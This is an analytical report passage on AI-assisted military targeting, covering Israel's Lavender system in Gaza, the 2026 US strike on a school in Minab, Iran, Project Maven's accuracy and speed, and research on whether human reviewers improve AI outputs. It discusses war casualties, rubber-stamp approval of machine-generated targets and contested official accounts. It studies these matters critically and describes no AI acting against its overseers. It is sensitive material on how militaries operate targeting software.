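In December 2024 the Washington Post published an investigation of Israel's military AI. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin cite it in a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?* for the view that the early reports of decisions made in seconds were "likely incorrect". They write that Lavender's use instead reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. They don't quote the Post or explain which of its findings contradicts the officers, and they add that the controversies over Israel's systems are beyond their paper's scope.

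According to the investigation's findings, as relayed by The Jerusalem Post, algorithms search intercepted communications, satellite footage and social networks for the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other military targets. An intelligence analyst vets the recommendations, and a senior officer adds those that pass to a "target bank". A former military leader who worked on the systems said soldiers could do a week's work in 30 minutes, for instance by finding tiny changes in years of satellite images that suggested a buried rocket launcher.

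These findings support the military's claim that its procedures include human review, but they do not refute the claim of 20-second reviews. The description of vetting concerns tunnels and rockets, the kind of target Gospel identifies, and an analyst can look for a buried launcher in the images. It doesn't state how long analysts spent on each target or what they checked when Lavender flagged a person. B. also reviewed every target he was given, but only to confirm that each was a man.

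Kahn and her co-authors also present two compatible claims as alternatives. According to the officers, commanders accepted Lavender's accuracy after the sample and therefore let reviewers do only a check that took seconds. Commanders may well have chosen the confidence level, as the footnote suggests, but that is no reason to doubt the officers' description of the check.

### Three explanations for the deaths

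If the officers are broadly right, there are three possible explanations for the high number of civilian deaths in these strikes. Reviewers may have deferred to the machine, commanders may have knowingly accepted a high error rate, or commanders may have permitted heavy civilian harm regardless of how a target was found. Different records would support each explanation.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
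|---|---|---|
| Reviewers deferred to the machine | Reviewers had the time, intelligence and permission to reject a name but approved it despite signs that it was wrong | Orders telling reviewers that they need not check |
| Commanders accepted a high error rate | The order that approved Lavender after the sample, and a log of who changed the cut-off and why | Orders requiring full checks that staff skipped without their commanders' knowledge |
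| Commanders permitted heavy civilian harm | Written limits on civilian deaths, and similar losses in strikes on targets that people had found without AI | Civilian deaths mostly confined to strikes on wrongly identified people |

The public evidence for deference is fairly weak. B. said that officers checked Lavender's choices at first and stopped once it seemed to be right most of the time, which is how automation bias usually develops. But the officers also said that they knew about the 10 percent error rate and had approval to go ahead anyway, so they may have been following a rule rather than trusting the machine. Deference may have been more important among commanders, if they still trusted the result of one sample after the cut-off and the conditions of the war had changed.

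The officers' testimony supports the second explanation much more strongly. One said that "mistakes were treated statistically", and that the protocol was to go ahead without being sure about the individual. Another defended this by saying that a junior militant was not worth an officer's time. He was describing a choice about how to use staff, and the army could probably have chosen differently. Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours of work. At ten minutes each, it would take 100 officers about eight working days. Ten minutes may be too short to establish whether someone is a fighter, but it is long enough to ask whether someone else now has the phone.

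B. gave a more serious reason for relying on the software. Everyone around him had lost people on 7 October, and he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may have been right that grieving analysts would make worse decisions, but the officers gave no error rate for human analysts to compare with Lavender's.

Even perfect identification would not have prevented most of the civilian deaths if the limits on civilian deaths per strike were as high as the officers say. One officer gave the example of a house containing one Hamas member and ten civilians. Suppose the army bombs 1,000 such houses, everyone inside dies, and Lavender is wrong about 100 of the men. The strikes kill 900 fighters and 10,100 civilians. A reviewer who stopped all 100 mistaken strikes would save 1,100 civilians, about 11 percent of the total. The other 9,000 would still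 die in strikes on correctly identified fighters. A properly enforced limit of five civilian deaths per strike would prevent all 1,000 strikes.

Evidence of permissive limits on civilian deaths also comes from strikes that had little to do with Lavender. In +972 Magazine's *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels*, 15 officers from military intelligence and the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, described attacks on senior Hamas commanders hiding underground. When the military didn't know exactly where a commander was, it bombed the residential area above, and it authorised "triple-digit numbers" of civilian deaths. A human review that only confirmed the commander's identity would not have protected the people in those buildings.

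Further testimony appeared in September 2026 in the documentary *NAZA*, whose title is the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. *NAZA* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) draws on interviews conducted over three years with 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. One said that in hundreds of cases he cleared a bombing even though he knew a family was going about its life at home, with a television on or a baby crying, adding that "the objective is to destroy". He was describing strikes he approved with good information about who was in the house, not out of ignorance or trust in a machine. Abraham and Szor conclude that the killing of civilians was intentional, which the Israeli military denies. The film is not fully independent of the 2024 report, because Abraham worked on both and had already published some of the soldiers' accounts.

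Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu also pressed for more strikes, according to a report in the Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth that Ben Daniel recounts. At a cabinet meeting some 48 hours into the war, the chief of staff said that the air force had hit 1,500 targets, and Netanyahu asked why it hadn't hit 5,000. Told that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets, he replied, "I don't care about targets," and demanded that it bring down buildings. If the report is accurate, a shortage of approved targets was limiting the bombing, and the software helped to end that shortage.

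Commanders could both accept errors and permit civilian harm, and each makes the other worse. A wrongly flagged man dies with his family because the army chose to attack him at home and permitted the deaths of the people around him. Officers deferring to the system fits less easily with an order not to check its output, since an officer can't ignore evidence out of trust while also being forbidden to spend time on it. But each may have been true of different officers, or of the same officers in different weeks.

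The software still matters because a limit on civilian deaths per strike does little to limit the total when software can keep supplying targets. An allowance of 20 civilian deaths per target would permit up to 1,000 deaths for a list of 50 senior commanders, and up to 740,000, nearly a third of Gaza's population, for a list of 37,000 names. Nobody has suggested that the army planned to kill on that scale. An Associated Press investigation published by Fortune (2025) found that by March 2024 the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models had reached nearly 200 times the level of the week before 7 October, but that figure covers far more than targeting and doesn't measure how carefully anyone reviewed a strike.

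## The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, a US missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. A recent photograph of the building could have exposed the mistake, which one analyst had noticed seven years earlier. By contrast, reviewers who received a name from Lavender usually had no evidence to show whether the man was a fighter.

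By late October the Pentagon had not published its investigation, so most of the public account rests on satellite images and anonymous officials.

### From naval base to target list

The school building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. ProPublica cites forensic work showing that maps have marked it as a school since at least 2013, when it still shared a compound with the base. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* reports that a wall went up between the two in 2015 and that the school had separate entrances by early 2016. Google Earth shows an outdoor play area as early as 2017.

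The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, maintains the US database of potential targets. An agency is responsible for keeping each entry current. One of the Post's sources thought the agency responsible for this site's entry was probably either the DIA or the intelligence staff of US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East. The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, says the move to an automated successor called MARS is years behind schedule.

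Sources disagree about how the database described the building. One told the Post that it was listed as a factory and approved as a target. Another knew only of an arms depot in the same area, and later reports describe a naval or IRGC facility. The database did not list a school in any of these versions.

An analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to the target database. In a U.S. Senate letter (2026), 25 Democratic senators cite reports that staff reviewed the site several more times in later years without updating the database. One of the 25, Kaine (2026), wrote separately that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a military target. The analyst's note never reached commanders. It is unclear whether other analysts read it, or whether the later reviewers missed the school or saw it and failed to correct the entry.

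The age of the imagery may not fully explain the mistake. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that the military used seven-year-old pictures. Those would date from about 2019, well after the wall and the play area appeared, so a careful analyst could have seen both. CNN's sources describe some of the target intelligence as a decade old, which would date it to about when the wall went up.

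CNN's July report gave the fullest account of the weeks before the war. According to a summary by China's state news agency Xinhua, Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets, and the staff had time to update only the most urgent entries. They started with missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that could threaten US forces. This order made sense for tracking location, but a building's use can change, and the staff did not update the school's entry. An image from December 2025 showed people apparently playing in the schoolyard.

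Both MIDB and MARS carried notices that information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. Two of the sources in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen's follow-up for CNN, said senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency".

The entry for the site was already wrong before Maven was involved. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a September Bloomberg investigation, in which people involved in the Pentagon's internal review said that Maven had included the site among those it recommended for attack on the first day. It is less clear when the site first became a target. Planners added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the war, but a former senior defence official told the Post that he would be surprised if this one wasn't on an older list. It could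 have been on such a list for years before Maven recommended it.

The Post also reported that Maven issued precise coordinates for targets in Iran. But the military's preliminary inquiry found that Central Command officers created the coordinates for this strike from outdated DIA data, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), a New York Times article in the Oman Observer.

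People normally review such targets once more in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, a Semafor article (Albergotti, 2026), explains that reviewers who notice an anomaly would flag the site for computer-vision software, which compares satellite images in fine detail. Nobody has said publicly whether anyone requested this comparison for Minab. A weakness of the procedure is that the software best at finding changes is used only after a person has noticed something odd.

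Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether the command asked for the optional vetting of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this step for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable.

### The strike and the death toll

The provincial governor said the strike took place around 10:45 a.m., about an hour after the bombing of Iran began. Abdollah Karyanipak, who had come to collect his two sons, told the Post he arrived around 11:20 and was waiting outside when the first missile hit. A media organisation with government ties was present at his interview. A satellite image from about 10:30 shows no damage, which is consistent with either time.

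Karyanipak heard three or four explosions. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two cruise missiles hit the school, and the others may have landed on the base next door. In July, 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026), an Associated Press report, still listed the number of munitions and the full names of the dead as unknown.

Counts of the dead differ by up to 26. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives both the local prosecutor's count and the UN mission's, and Human Rights Watch (2026) cites the figure Iranian authorities gave in March.

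| Who gave the figure | Total dead | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, cited by Cohen | 182 | 168 |
| Iranian authorities in March, cited by Human Rights Watch | at least 175 | no figure |
| A UN communication in July, cited by EconoTimes | at least 168 | no figure |
| Iranian health officials in March, cited by ProPublica | more than 165 | most victims under 12 |
| UN fact-finding mission in September, cited by EconoTimes | 157 | 123 |
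| Minab's prosecutor, cited by Shalev | 156 | 120 |

The UN mission's count is probably the best available. It differs from the prosecutor's by only one death, and both separate children from adults. The number 168 appears once as the number of children killed and once as a minimum death toll, so somebody may have mistaken a total for a count of children. Human Rights Watch matched some names on lists of victims with the labels on body bags and caskets, which confirms some deaths but not the total.

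The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. Video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school, and no other party to the war is known to have Tomahawks. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified in May that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. President Trump first blamed Iran, then said in June that he didn't think the United States had done it. In July he conceded that old intelligence or a US mistake was possible, but doubted anyone could ever reach a firm conclusion.

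### How the explanation changed

On 11 March, the New York Times reported the first official explanation, a preliminary finding that the US military had made a targeting mistake while attacking the base. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* quotes officials as calling the mistake "human error in wartime" that was unlikely to have resulted from new technology. The association calls AI's role unclear, but it also describes the school as part of an AI-generated target list that lacked adequate human supervision.

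A week later, Albergotti went further and reported that people, not AI, were to blame. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told him that analysts had missed subtle changes in satellite images and public information about the school, or had failed to enter it in the database. He argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more material than people can. Even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

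By July, reports of the unconnected note and the bypassed warnings had shifted attention to the systems around those analysts. In September, Bloomberg's sources drew attention back to AI. They said that some Central Command personnel had put too much confidence in Maven's recommendations, and that staff had taken minutes to produce target lists that used to take hours. They also mentioned cuts to the staff who protect civilians.

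The March and September accounts are compatible because they mostly explain different things. The officials in March explained why the military had the wrong information about the building, while Bloomberg's sources explained why nobody stopped the strike. Even if people were entirely to blame for the false database entry, software could still have made it easier for the next person to accept it.

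Albergotti's claim that AI would probably have avoided the error is harder to reconcile with Bloomberg's report. He may be right about an AI system set up to compare old and new images or search public listings. But if Bloomberg's sources are right, the AI-assisted system the military used recommended the school for attack. Those sources took part in the internal review, so they were probably closer to the evidence than Semafor's. Still, their charge of overconfidence is harder to establish than the date of a photograph, because it concerns what people were thinking.

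The UN mission published its findings in the same month. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. EconoTimes identifies the crime as a deliberate attack on a civilian object, while Shalev identifies it as an indiscriminate attack. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* notes that the mission also accused Tehran of crimes against humanity. Legal responsibility for the strike is a separate question from the software's role in it.

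On 23 October, David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision. He was giving his own assessment, not a finding of the investigation.

### Cuts to civilian-protection staff

According to Bloomberg's sources, specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike. The Pentagon had adopted a plan for such work in 2022, after a US missile in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine relatives. About 200 people eventually worked on it. Former staff told ProPublica that they would have begun preparing for a war with Iran months ahead by mapping where civilians were and updating the no-strike list.

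After Pete Hegseth became defence secretary in 2025, the Pentagon eliminated around 90 percent of its mission to reduce civilian harm, former personnel said. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, although it refilled "a handful" of posts for the Iran campaign. Central Command's spokesman denied reports that only one person was assigned to the mission but gave TribLive no other figure. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which coordinated the work, shrank from 40 staff to nine during 2025, according to a report obtained by The Intercept (2026). The Intercept reported in May that the Pentagon's watchdog had warned that the department "may not comply" with its policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires it to have.

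The cuts removed people whose job was to look for this kind of mistake, but they might not have found it. The target entry was wrong in 2023 and 2024, before the cuts. A former Pentagon official told TribLive that people knew the no-strike list was out of date during his time there, and that work on updating it stopped under Hegseth. But specialists preparing for a particular war would have had more reason to look closely at Minab than their colleagues did in 2023.

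Nobody has disclosed whether the school was on the no-strike list. If it wasn't, the list had failed in the same way as the target database. If it was, the military had listed the same building as both protected and a target, and either nobody compared the two lists or nobody acted on the result.

Critics of the programme argued that the laws of war and ordinary targeting procedures already protect civilians, and that more oversight could make commanders hesitate. Minab is a difficult case for their argument, because the ordinary procedures failed several times to exclude the school as a target.

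### Could the reviewers have stopped it?

A person almost certainly approved the strike. US procedure requires human approval, and a former senior defence official told the Post that it usually comes from a three-star commander. Cooper said in March that humans would always decide "what to shoot and what not to shoot". Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack. So Petraeus is probably right, but his remark doesn't show whether the approval could have stopped a mistake.

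The recent image, public maps and the 2019 note contained the information that would have exposed the error. It is not known whether any of it was in the target folder. A commander approving about 1,000 targets for the first day could hardly have studied photographs of each one. Albergotti writes that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was military unless they compared current images with older ones.

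Even without knowing that the building was a school, the approving commander had enough reason, from the notices in the databases, to send the target back or leave it off the list. If CNN's sources are right, senior commanders were clearly warned, had the authority to stop the strike, and went ahead anyway, so their involvement was not symbolic. They accepted the risk of attacking unchecked targets, much as Israeli commanders reportedly accepted Lavender's error rate. The Israelis had at least checked a sample first, whereas no public account mentions an estimate of how many old entries on Iran were wrong.

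In the commanders' defence, the notices apparently covered Iranian targets in general, so they didn't show which building was a school. Heeding them would have meant checking a great many sites or postponing some attacks. But the United States helped choose when the war began, and the 25 senators point out that the administration had spent weeks planning it. Staff had also put the site in the lower-priority group, so postponing that strike would probably have had few drawbacks.

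The analysts who reviewed the site over the years had far more time than the commander. If each review had an independent 80 percent chance of catching a wrong target, like Reviewer B in the earlier example, a wrong entry would get through three reviews less than once in 100 times. The school stayed in the target database, which suggests that the reviews were worse than that or that they all relied on the same faulty information. This doesn't prove either explanation, since the public knows about this site only because the mistake killed people. If the database contained 500 wrong entries, about four would get through three such reviews by chance. Still, the unconnected note points to shared bad information, because anyone who worked only from the target database would not have seen it.

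The analyst who spotted the change in 2019 had the information and competence needed for substantive review, but apparently had no effective way to get the site off the list. Kaine has asked the Pentagon what formal procedures there are for reporting such concerns, and what happens to a target after someone raises one.

There may also have been too few people with targeting skills. Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had become a moribund career field during two decades of counterterrorism. He said he could barely find people for targeting jobs even in 2017. But he saw no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

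### What difference Maven made

Maven's part in the strike is easier to judge when compared with the other failures. The table shows what would probably have happened if just one thing had been different.

| Single change | Probable result |
|---|---|
| The database identified the building as a school | No strike, because staff would have removed it from the target list |
| The 2019 note reached the people who maintained the database | No strike, if they acted on it |
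| Commanders required a fresh check of every target | Probably no strike, since a recent image showed people in the schoolyard |
| Civilian-harm specialists assessed the site | Perhaps no strike, if they consulted a public map |
| Staff drew up the first-day list without Maven | Uncertain, because the false entry would still have been there |

Maven did not create the false entry, and people working without Maven had missed or ignored the school for years. Other teams have made similar mistakes without it. In 2015, a US gunship fired on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. A military investigation found that a series of human and system errors had led the team to mistake the hospital for a Taliban target. Working without AI would therefore probably not have been enough for a team in 2026 to recognise the school.

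A team without Maven might have spared the school by working more slowly. If it could have prepared only 300 targets for the first day instead of 1,000, it would have started with launchers and aircraft and might not have reached a low-priority building beside a naval base. The children would have survived that day without anyone finding the mistake, but the building could still have been a target the following week. The delay would have saved them permanently only if somebody had used the time to look at a new photograph.

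Overconfidence in Maven may also have contributed. A ranked list from a modern system may look freshly checked even if the software has only reused an old label. Officers showed automation bias if they believed that Maven had verified the site, despite notices that the information needed updating, but not if they knew that nobody had verified it and approved it to save time. Bloomberg's account points to the first explanation and CNN's to the second. Different officers may have failed in different ways, but better training in the limits of AI would help only with the first failing.

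The software apparently carried an old human mistake into a new list of targets, and people who could have stopped the strike did not. On the evidence so far, Minab fits the criticism that Maven let the military assemble targets faster than it was prepared to check them, but it does not fit well with the critics' strongest claim, that the software in effect made the decision.

### What has changed and what is still secret

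Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relies on Bloomberg's reporting. The software now reassesses the underlying intelligence, flags inconsistencies and helps analysts judge whether a building is civilian or military. Staff also use more open-source information and have stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. Maven still can't correct the authoritative databases by itself, so a false entry stays there until a person changes it.

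The military has kept much of its own inquiry from outsiders. It completed the first two stages of its damage assessment within a week, which indicated that the United States was responsible. As of early July, it had not ordered the usual third stage, in which DIA analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a notable strike, and said that Central Command had restricted the interviews with those involved to a handful of officers. A US official replied that the independent investigation replaced the third stage and needed more time because the failures went back years.

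The investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. In October, Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth to say by the 26th when they would be made public. Bloomberg reported on 15 October that senior officials planned to wait until after the November midterm elections, and as of 23 October the Pentagon had not announced a date.

Outsiders still don't know who approved the target, how long that person spent on it or what was in the folder. They also don't know whether Maven showed the age of the intelligence beside its recommendation. If it did, the approving officer had a warning on the screen. If it presented the site as a current IRGC facility, much more of the blame would fall on whoever designed the display and allowed the military to use it for a first-day target list.

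## The effect on errors and civilian harm

In Minab, neither the software nor the people using it caught a false target, but one strike can't show whether such mistakes are more common with AI than without it. Symbolic approval also doesn't necessarily increase civilian deaths. The effect depends on how accurate the software is, how good a real reviewer would have been, and how many strikes the military carries out.

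### Three comparisons

Critics usually compare software that nobody checks with the same software under careful review, while defenders usually compare the software with analysts working without it. Either side can also count errors per strike or total errors, and the two counts can lead to opposite conclusions.

Suppose analysts without AI choose 1,000 targets and get 10 percent of them wrong. An AI system halves the error rate and lets the military attack five times as many targets. With symbolic review, staff approve everything the system recommends. With strong review, they stop 80 percent of wrong recommendations and reject 5 percent of right ones, like Reviewer B in the earlier example.

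| Arrangement | Strikes | Wrongful strikes | Share of strikes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| AI with symbolic review | 5,000 | 250 | 5% |
| AI with strong review | about 4,560 | 50 | 1.1% |

A defender can truthfully say that AI with symbolic review halved the error rate. People living under the bombing can reply that wrongful strikes rose from 100 to 250, and a critic of the approval process can add that proper review would have prevented 200 of those 250.

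Total errors are the number of strikes multiplied by the error rate. If strikes rise fivefold, the error rate has to fall by more than 80 percent before the total falls. In the example, that means an error rate below 2 percent, which only strong review achieves. But strong review requires more reviewers as the target list grows. A military that needs 20 reviewers for 1,000 targets needs 100 for 5,000, and much of the software's appeal is that it saves staff.

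Strikes on correct targets also kill bystanders, as the bombing of family homes in Gaza showed. If one bystander dies in every ten such strikes, these deaths rise from 90 with analysts alone to 475 with the AI system.

### Whether faster means more

GZERO Media (2026) reports a real fivefold increase, citing Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Project Maven. She said Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards.

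Actual strikes have been far fewer than that capacity would allow. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* puts the US total at more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of roughly 340 a day. Aircraft, bombs and a shortage of worthwhile targets presumably limited the pace too. Manson told Tech Policy Press that the 1,000 targets struck on the first day were not necessarily due to AI. The pace was still unusually fast. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, found that the United States and Israel declared more targets hit in the first 100 hours than the coalition against ISIS did in its first six months, according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026).

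A defender of the software can object that faster strikes need not mean more strikes. If the military would have attacked the same 5,000 targets over a longer period, analysts with a 10 percent error rate would have made 500 mistakes, and the software would prevent 250 of them. The 2.5-fold rise in errors assumes that the additional 4,000 strikes would otherwise never have happened. The effect on total errors therefore depends heavily on whether the software speeds up work on an existing target list or keeps adding to it.

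The Iran war gives some support to each view. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, cites an Axios report that by July Admiral Cooper had told Washington the target list was mostly exhausted. That suggests the number of targets was limited and the military was simply working through them faster. But speed is meant to shorten the war, and in late November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

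### When a reviewer improves on the machine

Researchers in medicine and other civilian fields have measured how people and AI perform together and apart. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in a meta-analysis. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) higher than people working alone, but 0.23 lower than either people or AI alone, whichever did better.

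*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the average combines two opposite results. The combination beat the human alone by 0.46 when the human was the stronger of the two, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. The overall loss is also less certain than it is often made to sound. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that it disappeared when the researchers looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

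Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and read the studies. By October they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 70 percent of people without it. The combination again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. This gap comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers, but it is in the same direction as the 2024 result, despite newer technology and almost entirely different studies.

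In the newer analysis, teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, whether compared with people working alone or with the better of the person and the AI working alone. People also gained more from AI that explained its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these findings as leads for further experiments, because the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

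Human involvement can make decisions worse when the AI system is more accurate than the person. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes a study of lung cancer diagnosis from CT scans in which experienced radiologists were right about 60 percent of the time and an AI system 80 percent. Radiologists using the system made worse diagnoses than the system did alone. Studies of baggage screening and of matching faces in photographs have found the same. The article suggests that this happens because people want to contribute, underrate the machine even after seeing its record, and trust human judgement more. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which people become complacent after a run of accurate outputs.

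Improving on a machine also gets harder as the machine gets more accurate. In a yes-or-no task, a reviewer makes the machine more accurate only if more than half of their overrides are right. If only 10 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong, Reviewer B would stop eight of those 10 but also reject about 50 correct ones, so mistakes would rise from 10 to about 52.

### How far this carries over to targeting

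A reviewer who approves everything does not change the AI's output, so the closest match to symbolic review in these experiments is the AI working alone. The closest match to substantive review is a human and the AI working together. The experiments suggest that where software is much better than people at a task, symbolic review might sometimes produce fewer mistakes than conscientious review, which is a difficulty for critics of the practice.

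But studies of accuracy usually count every mistake equally, which a military shouldn't do. In the example just given, the reviewer increased the total number of errors but cut wrongful strikes from ten to two. A reviewer in targeting can normally only veto attacks, so most of the harm they do by overriding a better machine is in preventing attacks, though a force under fire may find that harm unacceptable.

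The researchers also knew the right answer to every case, so they could tell that the AI was better. A military would have to show that its software outperforms its analysts at the same task before it could argue for using the software without human intervention.

Conditions in war are also less stable than in a hospital, and armies use decoys to fool sensors, a problem that medical scanning doesn't have. The finding about dividing the work probably transfers best. Software can search thousands of images for vehicles, while people use other information to find out what a building is used for now.

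### Maven's published accuracy

The best-known accuracy figures for a military system come from Bloomberg's 2024 reporting on Maven. According to The Kyiv Independent's account of that reporting, soldiers using various types of imagery correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and only 30 percent in snow.

These numbers are for recognising a tank, but writers often quote them as though they measured how often Maven picks the right target. The numbers don't cover whether a building is a school, whether a man belongs to an armed group, or whether an attack would be lawful.

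The share of tanks that software identifies does not show how often it mistakes civilian vehicles for tanks. That error matters most to civilians because it may get a driver killed, whereas missing a tank means the military loses a target. Suppose an area contains 100 tanks and 900 civilian lorries, and the software finds 60 of the tanks. If it also labels nine lorries as tanks, 87 percent of the vehicles it labels as tanks are real tanks. If it mislabels 90 lorries, only 40 percent are. In both cases, the software identifies 60 percent of the tanks.

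Other published figures vary so widely that they can't all describe the same thing:

| Reported accuracy | What it describes | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| About 80% | People, vehicles and types of building in drone video, a week into combat trials in the Middle East | Trajectory Magazine, citing Defense One |
| Below 30%, at times below 10% | The first generation of models in new terrain and uncertain conditions | Bot Mutiny, relaying Manson's book |
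| Below 30% | Desert terrain where weather can change the landscape abruptly | Airwars |

Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* doesn't explain how the 80 percent figure was calculated, so the later figure of 60 percent doesn't prove that Maven got worse. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) and Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) agree with Bloomberg that performance depends heavily on the surroundings, so a single average is of little use to a commander in a particular place.

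No newer accuracy figure for Maven seems to be public, and the old ones are probably a poor guide to its object recognition today because AI has improved so fast since 2024. The recent figures are about speed and are hard to interpret. The former head of the US agency that runs Maven's image analysis spoke of 1,000 an hour, which Airwars reports as targeting "decisions" and The Independent as "recommendations". That rate would amount to 24,000 a day, nearly five times Manson's figure, so the two figures must measure different things.

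If soldiers were better than Maven at recognising tanks, the civilian research suggests that their review should have improved its results, provided they examined what it flagged. Manson describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets came up, with little idea why the machine had flagged them. Review of this kind adds nothing to the machine's accuracy, even if the analyst is 84 percent accurate and the machine only 60 percent.

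Even a correct detection can lead to a wrongful death. Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that during the 2019 raid on the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off a third man's arm. The survivor said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If he was telling the truth, the case would still count as a success in a test of object detection, because there really was a vehicle.

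### The case that AI reduces harm

Human crews made terrible targeting errors long before AI, including at Kunduz and on the Vincennes. Ramos (2026) describes one of his own in *We Shot the Wrong People*. In August 2009 he was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the Afghan mountains, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised the team to fire, and they hit the wrong location, wounding two Rangers.

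Ramos opposes letting machines make such decisions, but he thinks a system that merged the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. This is plausible, but only if one of the feeds contained information that contradicted the others, such as the position of the other platoons. Flagging contradictions is also a better use of software than producing another confident report that agrees with the rest.

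Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. An AI system that copies existing military tasks can speed up this kind of error. A system built to question assumptions might catch such errors by comparing old and new images of every building on a list, which no human staff would have time to do.

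Software can also warn about protected places. Maven's display outlines friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue, according to the encyclopedia entry *Project Maven*. A blue outline around a hospital could stop a tired officer from making an obvious mistake. To protect schools and clinics missing from the no-strike list, the software would have to search for signs of them itself. Lewis said that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. If so, software could help protect civilians, but that doesn't show that the systems militaries have been using do.

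Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but commanders mostly cite gains in speed. The Washington Institute reports, for instance, that AI cut the time needed to get threat warnings to American cockpits from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Faster warnings may well have saved aircrews' lives, but they don't show whether the targets were right.

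Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, accept that greater precision could in theory reduce civilian casualties, but find no evidence that it is doing so. They argue that precision means little if the number and speed of strikes leave no time to catch mistakes. Their claim that the available evidence points in the opposite direction is harder to support. Many civilians died in Gaza and Iran, but nobody has shown how many would have died if the same commanders had fought the same wars under the same rules without AI.

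### Somalia before and after Maven

The closest thing to such a comparison comes from Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven in December 2017. Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes there since 2007, and Shabibi used its records to compare the two years before Maven with the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the figures.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
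| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

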